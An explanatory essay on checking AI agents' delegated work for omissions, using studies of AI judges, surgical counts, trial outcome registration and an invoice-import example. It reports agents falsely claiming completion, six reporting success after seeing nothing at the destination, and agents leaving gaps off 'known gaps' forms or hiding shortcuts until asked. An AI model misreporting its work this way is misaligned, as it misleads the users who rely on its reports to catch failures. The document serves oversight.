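Some judges of agents' work give a separate verdict on each requirement. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, describes one called Agent-as-a-Judge, an agent that can use tools and examine another agent's steps as well as its output. According to the survey, this judge's verdicts were closer to the human evaluators' collective judgement than any single evaluator's were. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) explains that the evaluators were three of the researchers who developed the method. Each spent between 16.5 and 22 hours on the first round, and together they spent another 9.5 hours settling disagreements.

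More recent results on code are less impressive. In *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), two software engineers reviewed 148 of a model's verdicts on whether coding agents had met particular requirements. The model and the engineers agreed in 71.0% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.473:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 45% agreement, and the model's agreement was a little under halfway from that level to 100%.

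A user looking for omissions needs to know how often the model wrongly accepts a requirement. The engineers agreed with 89.2% of its "Satisfied" verdicts. At that rate, if the model marked all 20 requirements of a task as satisfied, it would be wrong about two of them. The user could let the model's verdicts guide which requirements to check first, but would still have to check the important ones it had accepted.

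AI judges of scientific code show similar limits. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), a model and subject experts scored 40 attempts on a five-point scale. Their scores differed by at most one point 80% of the time, and their weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.69. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents judged code that converts neuroscience data. Their ratings matched human ratings better when they had a person's solution for comparison, but the correlation was still only about 0.50. The agents caught most of the faults but also objected to many correct decisions.

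These agreement figures don't separate missing work from work that is present but wrong, so a judge could have a good score and still overlook omissions. Nobody seems to have repeated the clinical experiment on agents' finished programs, using both complete programs and ones with known omissions, and giving the judge an open question in one condition and a list in another. Omissions could be harder to detect in programs than in clinical notes, because a note contains a fact if it states it, whereas a function may be only a stub. They could also be easier to detect, because a model with the right tools can run the program, make a database write fail, and see whether the invoice arrives.

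## Review habits that bring omissions to light

Some of the best checks for omissions are possible only if the company prepares for them before the agent finishes. The company can run the old rounding test on the new program only if somebody saved that test before the agent started. It can match invoices by name only if it asked the agent to store the names.

### Before the work

The company should write its reference list before the agent starts. The list needs one row per requirement, as in a traceability matrix, plus the names of the 240 files and a saved copy of the tests. The agent should be able to read the requirements but not change them, because otherwise it could make the work match the list by deleting a row.

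Hospitals and medical journals have relied on independent lists for years, and researchers have measured how many omissions get through anyway.

### The surgical count

Before closing a wound, an operating team counts its sponges, needles and instruments to make sure none is still inside the patient. *Surgical counting* describes the standard procedure, in which at least two people count, one at the operating table and one away from it. They count each item when it comes into use and again at the end. If the numbers differ, they recount and can take an X-ray before closing the wound.

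*Retained surgical sponges, needles and instruments* summarises a study by Egorova and colleagues of 153,263 operations. Teams left an item inside the patient in 22 of them. The surgical count showed a mismatch in 17 of these cases, a sensitivity of 77%, and no mismatch in the other five. It also showed a mismatch in roughly 1,000 operations where nothing had been left behind. Only 1.6% of mismatches, or about 1 in 60, meant a retained item, but the rate across all operations was about 1 in 7,000.

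*Retained surgical sponges*, an analysis of 319 sponges left in patients between 2012 and 2017, reports much worse figures. Staff had done a count in 247 cases and recorded it as correct in 199 of them (80.6%). The difference probably comes from how each study found its cases. Egorova and colleagues used a system that also collected near misses, so their 17 may include items that the team recovered because the count was off. When a count works, the team usually removes the sponge in time, so it never enters a collection of retained sponges. The 80.6% therefore shows that a count recorded as correct can be wrong, not that counts usually fail.

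A small counting error is enough to hide a sponge left in a patient. If a pack holds 11 sponges and the nurse writes down 10, the team will stop looking once it finds 10. In a test with 1,070 gauze pads, people counting by hand missed only about 0.3% of the pads but got the total wrong in four of 35 rounds (*Evaluation of radiofrequency electronic system in intraoperative monitoring of surgical textiles*). Hariharan and Lobo (2014), in *Authors’ Response*, blame counting errors on distraction and multitasking, which they link to long operations, emergencies and changes of staff.

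People get distracted when comparing two lists of file names, which is a good reason to use a script. But a script can't correct a list that was wrong from the start. The company also needs a rule for what to do when two checks disagree. In one of the 319 cases, the count came out correct, and the staff then ignored an electronic detector's alarm for a sponge.

### Registered outcomes in medical trials

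Researchers who run a clinical trial have to register in advance which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure after a year. The entry is public and dated, so readers can check the published report against it. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of 2015. They used the trial's detailed plan if a version from before the trial began was public, and the registry entry if not.

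If a report declared a change to its outcomes, the researchers counted those outcomes as correctly reported, so the missing outcomes were silent omissions.

| Type of outcome | Planned | Reported somewhere | Missing without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary (the main question of the trial) | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| Secondary | 818 | 451 | 367 |

Four of the 78 primary outcomes appeared only as secondary ones. Overall, the reports handled 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary outcomes correctly. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. In all, 58 of the 67 trials had at least one discrepancy. Reviewers had to match outcomes one by one to find the gaps, because 386 outcomes had disappeared and 365 had been added, so the total had barely changed.

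The registered lists made this check possible but hadn't prevented the omissions. The comparison took one to seven hours per trial. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals published none. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that any interested reader could do the comparison.

A company is in the same position if it saves a list of requirements but accepts the import without checking it against the list. Somebody has to compare the two before the company accepts the import, while it can still send the work back.

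### Taking completion from the result

At hand-over, the agent reports that the import is complete. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested how far such statements can be trusted. Agents running seven models worked on a real data service spread over several storage sites. One task was to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived, and the other was to delete a file from every site. A separate program, which the agents couldn't influence, checked the sites every three seconds until a 30-second deadline.

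Each task had 56 runs under normal conditions. The agents failed to meet the deadline in 23 of the copying runs and 16 of the deletion runs. The researchers then worked out what a user would have concluded from less evidence:

| Basis for accepting the work | Failed copies accepted, of 23 | Successful copies not accepted, of 33 | Failed deletions accepted, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
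| No failed calls or service alarms | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model's reading of the agent's log | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the sites when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Relying on the agents' reports thus meant wrongly counting 21 of the 56 copying runs as complete, compared with 1 when relying on a single check of the storage sites. Most of the failures were omissions rather than delays. In 19 of the 23, the file never arrived while the researchers were watching, because the agent had sent it to the wrong place or hadn't sent it at all.

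In 20 of the 21 false reports, the agent had looked at something before reporting. Six agents saw nothing at the destination and reported success anyway. Five took the service's acceptance of the job as proof that the file had arrived, and four read the folder's size instead of the file's. A work report that includes "I verified the result" is therefore weak evidence unless the reader knows what the agent looked at.

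The model that read the logs accepted no failures, but this was of little use because it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. Checking the sites once worked well for copying but missed more than half of the failed deletions. A site can still hold a deleted file's data after the file disappears from view, so the check must also look for the data and may need repeating. For the invoice import, the company should count the entries after all pending writes have finished.

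In further runs, the checking program held back the agent's announcement until the check passed. If the check failed, the program either waited or sent the agent back to work. All 56 copying runs under normal conditions then succeeded, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. This added 5% to 17% to the cost of running the two models with billing data. But the check covered only what the researchers had specified. It compared file sizes, so a file of the right size with the wrong contents would have passed. Similarly, 240 database entries could pass a count even if the agent had converted every amount at the fixed rate.

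Orzechowski and colleagues also tried giving agents the exact destination, the condition for success and the deadline. Failures fell from 23 to 8 out of 56, which is a good reason to let the agent read the list. But the agents reported six of those eight failures as complete, so the company still has to check.

### Progress reports during the work

Many tools rely on the model's own account of its progress to decide whether an agent should continue. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) tested these accounts in simulated customer service. The agent had to end each message with a tag for its stage: gathering information, about to act, partly done or finished. The researchers worked out the correct tag from the state of the test system.

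In telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag at 87% to 89% of checkpoints after the work was complete, but at only 6% to 12% during it. Most wrong mid-task tags were for an earlier stage, though some marked the task complete too soon. Claude Opus 5 and two other recent models were right at 74% to 100% of checkpoints mid-task but at only 48% to 64% after completion, because they often reported finished work as unfinished. Users therefore can't correct for these errors by always assuming that the agent is too optimistic.

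A missing progress report is a reason to check the state of the work rather than discard it. In a separate set of scripted tasks with eight models, Wang and colleagues tested a rule that ended the session when a report was missing. The rule ended 22.7% of runs before the work was done, while false claims of completion ended only 1.6%. Agents completed 40.8% of tasks under this rule and 53.8% in a set-up that required no progress reports. The instructions also differed between the two, so the rule may not account for the whole gap, and two models produced most of the stops.

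### Reading the list before the work

The reviewer should read the requirements before opening the program or the work report, and ask two questions about each requirement. The first is where the program meets it, and the answer should be a line of code or a database entry. The second is what shows that this part runs, such as a test that fails when someone deletes the function's body.

No study seems to have directly tested whether this reading order helps people review agents' work. The case for it rests on the experiments with charts and fault trees, in which people noticed more absences after a prompt and fewer when they started from an incomplete list. A work report is likely to be an incomplete list, so reading it last is safer.

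Developers can't rely on the agent to find its own gaps. In the sessions studied by Tang and colleagues, only 9.33% of the problems were visibly resolved, and 91.49% of those required an explicit correction from the developer. The second figure is high partly because the study excluded gaps that an agent found and repaired unprompted.

### Asking the agent what it left out

A user can also ask the agent for a list of what it did not do. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested several ways of asking. GPT-5.6-sol read 100 invented logs of an agent's work, each ending with a question that the agent could answer only with data from a query that had never returned. These are the results by type of request:

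| Request | Result in 100 logs |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 73 answers didn't mention the missing data |
| The question and "Be honest in your response." | 9 answers didn't mention it |
| The question and a form with a section for open items | 70 answers didn't mention it, and 70 forms declared that nothing was open |

The form, which most resembles a standard "known gaps" heading in a work report, was the least useful. The gap appeared on the form in only 30 logs, and in all 30 the written answer mentioned it too. The appeal to honesty worked much better, but most of those answers added a caveat and then used the incomplete data anyway.

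The most specific question worked best. When Rocchia asked whether any tool call had missing or unreturned data, the model correctly answered yes for all 110 logs in that check. But all of those logs had gaps, so a model that always answered yes would have scored the same. The experiment also used only one model, on short logs it hadn't produced, and Rocchia had designed the form.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that coding agents disclosed all 55 of their shortcuts when asked for a final report, though two of the models had disclosed none of 52 before being asked. But Smyth and colleagues made a similar request in the OverclaimBench prompts, and most of the incomplete reviews they collected were still misleading. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can find a shortcut again in what it wrote, but nothing in its recent work reminds it of a file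 it didn't read.

Asking an agent directly about its progress can recover a report it left out, but it doesn't help once the agent has given a wrong answer. When models had left out their progress tag, Wang and colleagues asked them what the current stage was, and 98% of the answers were right, although all of these cases were at the same early stage. When models had already claimed completion too soon, they repeated the wrong answer all 820 times they were asked.

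The wording should also refer to the whole task. When the researchers removed the tool for the last step and assigned that step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have meant that nothing remained for *them* to do. An agent without a key for the exchange-rate service could call its work complete in the same sense.

The company should therefore ask narrow questions, such as "Which of the 240 files have no entry in the database?" and "Which of the old tests did not run?", before telling the agent what it has already found. If the agent answers "none" when the company knows about the 60 missing files, the company has reason to doubt the agent's other answers. The company can add any gap the agent admits to its list, but it shouldn't remove a gap just because the agent denies it.

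### The invoice import from start to finish

Put together, the routine for the invoice import looks like this:

| Step | What the company does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the work | Writes one row per requirement, and saves the file names and the old tests | Nobody has decided what happens when the exchange-rate service is down |
| 2. At hand-over | Matches the saved file names to the database | 60 files have no entry |
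| 3. At hand-over | Runs the saved tests on the new program | The rounding test fails |
| 4. During review | Looks for the code that gets the live rate, and connects a simulated service that returns 0.5 | The program still uses 0.9137 |
| 5. During review | Looks for the code that repeats a failed write, and makes a write fail | There is no retry |
| 6. After the review | Asks the agent what it did not do, then reads the work report | Possibly gaps that no row covers |

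Steps 2 and 3 come first because a computer can do them in minutes without anyone reading code. The company should complete the later steps before it sends the work back, because an agent told only about the 60 missing files may import them at the same fixed rate. After the repairs, the company should repeat steps 2 to 5, since a repair can introduce new omissions.

No row covers the duplicated invoices, but the company might still find them by accident. If the database stores invoice numbers as well as file names, two entries with the same number will stand out in step 2.

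### Reviewer time and false alarms

This routine takes time, and it isn't always worth it. A simple estimate can help. Let p be the chance that the work has an omission, d the share of omissions that the check catches, H the cost of an omission that nobody notices, and C the cost of the check. The check pays for itself when

p × d × H > C.

Suppose 30% of such jobs have an omission, and a 30-minute check catches 80% of those omissions. The check is worth doing if an unnoticed omission would do more harm than losing 30 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8) = 125 minutes of work. Leaving sixty suppliers unpaid would easily do more harm than that, but a missing heading in an internal note would not.

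Reviewers will also spend time on false alarms, since some requirements will look unmet only because the agent used different words. Goldacre and colleagues know of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they recorded, and in both, the trial report had described the outcome in unfamiliar terms. Three people had examined each trial, so a hurried reviewer would probably make more mistakes.

False alarms matter more when omissions are rare. The surgical count in Egorova's study caught 77% of retained items and raised a false alarm in 0.7% of the other operations. If a check on agents' work were equally accurate and 30 of 100 jobs had an omission, it would flag about 23 of those 30 and probably no more than one complete job. If only one job in 100 had an omission, nearly half of the check's alarms would be false. So if agents improve, a growing share of alarms will be false, and reviewers may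 start to ignore them.

A clean result is less reassuring when omissions are common. In the first case, about 7 of the 76 jobs that passed would still have an omission. When a surgical count matched, the chance that an item had been left in the patient was only about 1 in 30,000, mainly because items are rarely left behind.

### Lists that go stale

Requirements change while the agent works. Twenty more invoices may arrive in the folder, or the company may decide to use a yearly budget rate after all. A reviewer who relies on the old list will then report omissions that aren't there and miss new ones.

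The editors who disagreed with Goldacre and colleagues raised the same problem. Those at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that registry entries are often outdated or vague and that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice. Their complaint about registry entries had some basis, since Goldacre's team found three different sets of planned outcomes for one trial, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. But the reporting guidelines already allowed researchers to change their outcomes, provided that the report declared and explained each change.

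The same rule works for delegated tasks. The company should keep one list of requirements, and only the person who made the request should change it, recording a date and reason each time. If the agent thinks a requirement is wrong or impossible, it can propose a change, but the requirement stays on the list until that person agrees. If files keep arriving in a folder, the company can set a cut-off time and save the list of file names then.

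### Small tasks

For a small job, listing the requirements and testing each one can take longer than doing the work. If an agent renames 12 files, the user can look at all 12. If it writes a five-line script for a single use, writing the script again may be quicker than checking it against a list.

Users can also give the same request to a second agent and compare the two results. Any difference is worth checking, because one agent may have done something the other left out. This takes little of the user's time, but it can't reveal an omission that both agents made, and two agents given the same vague request may well leave out the same thing.
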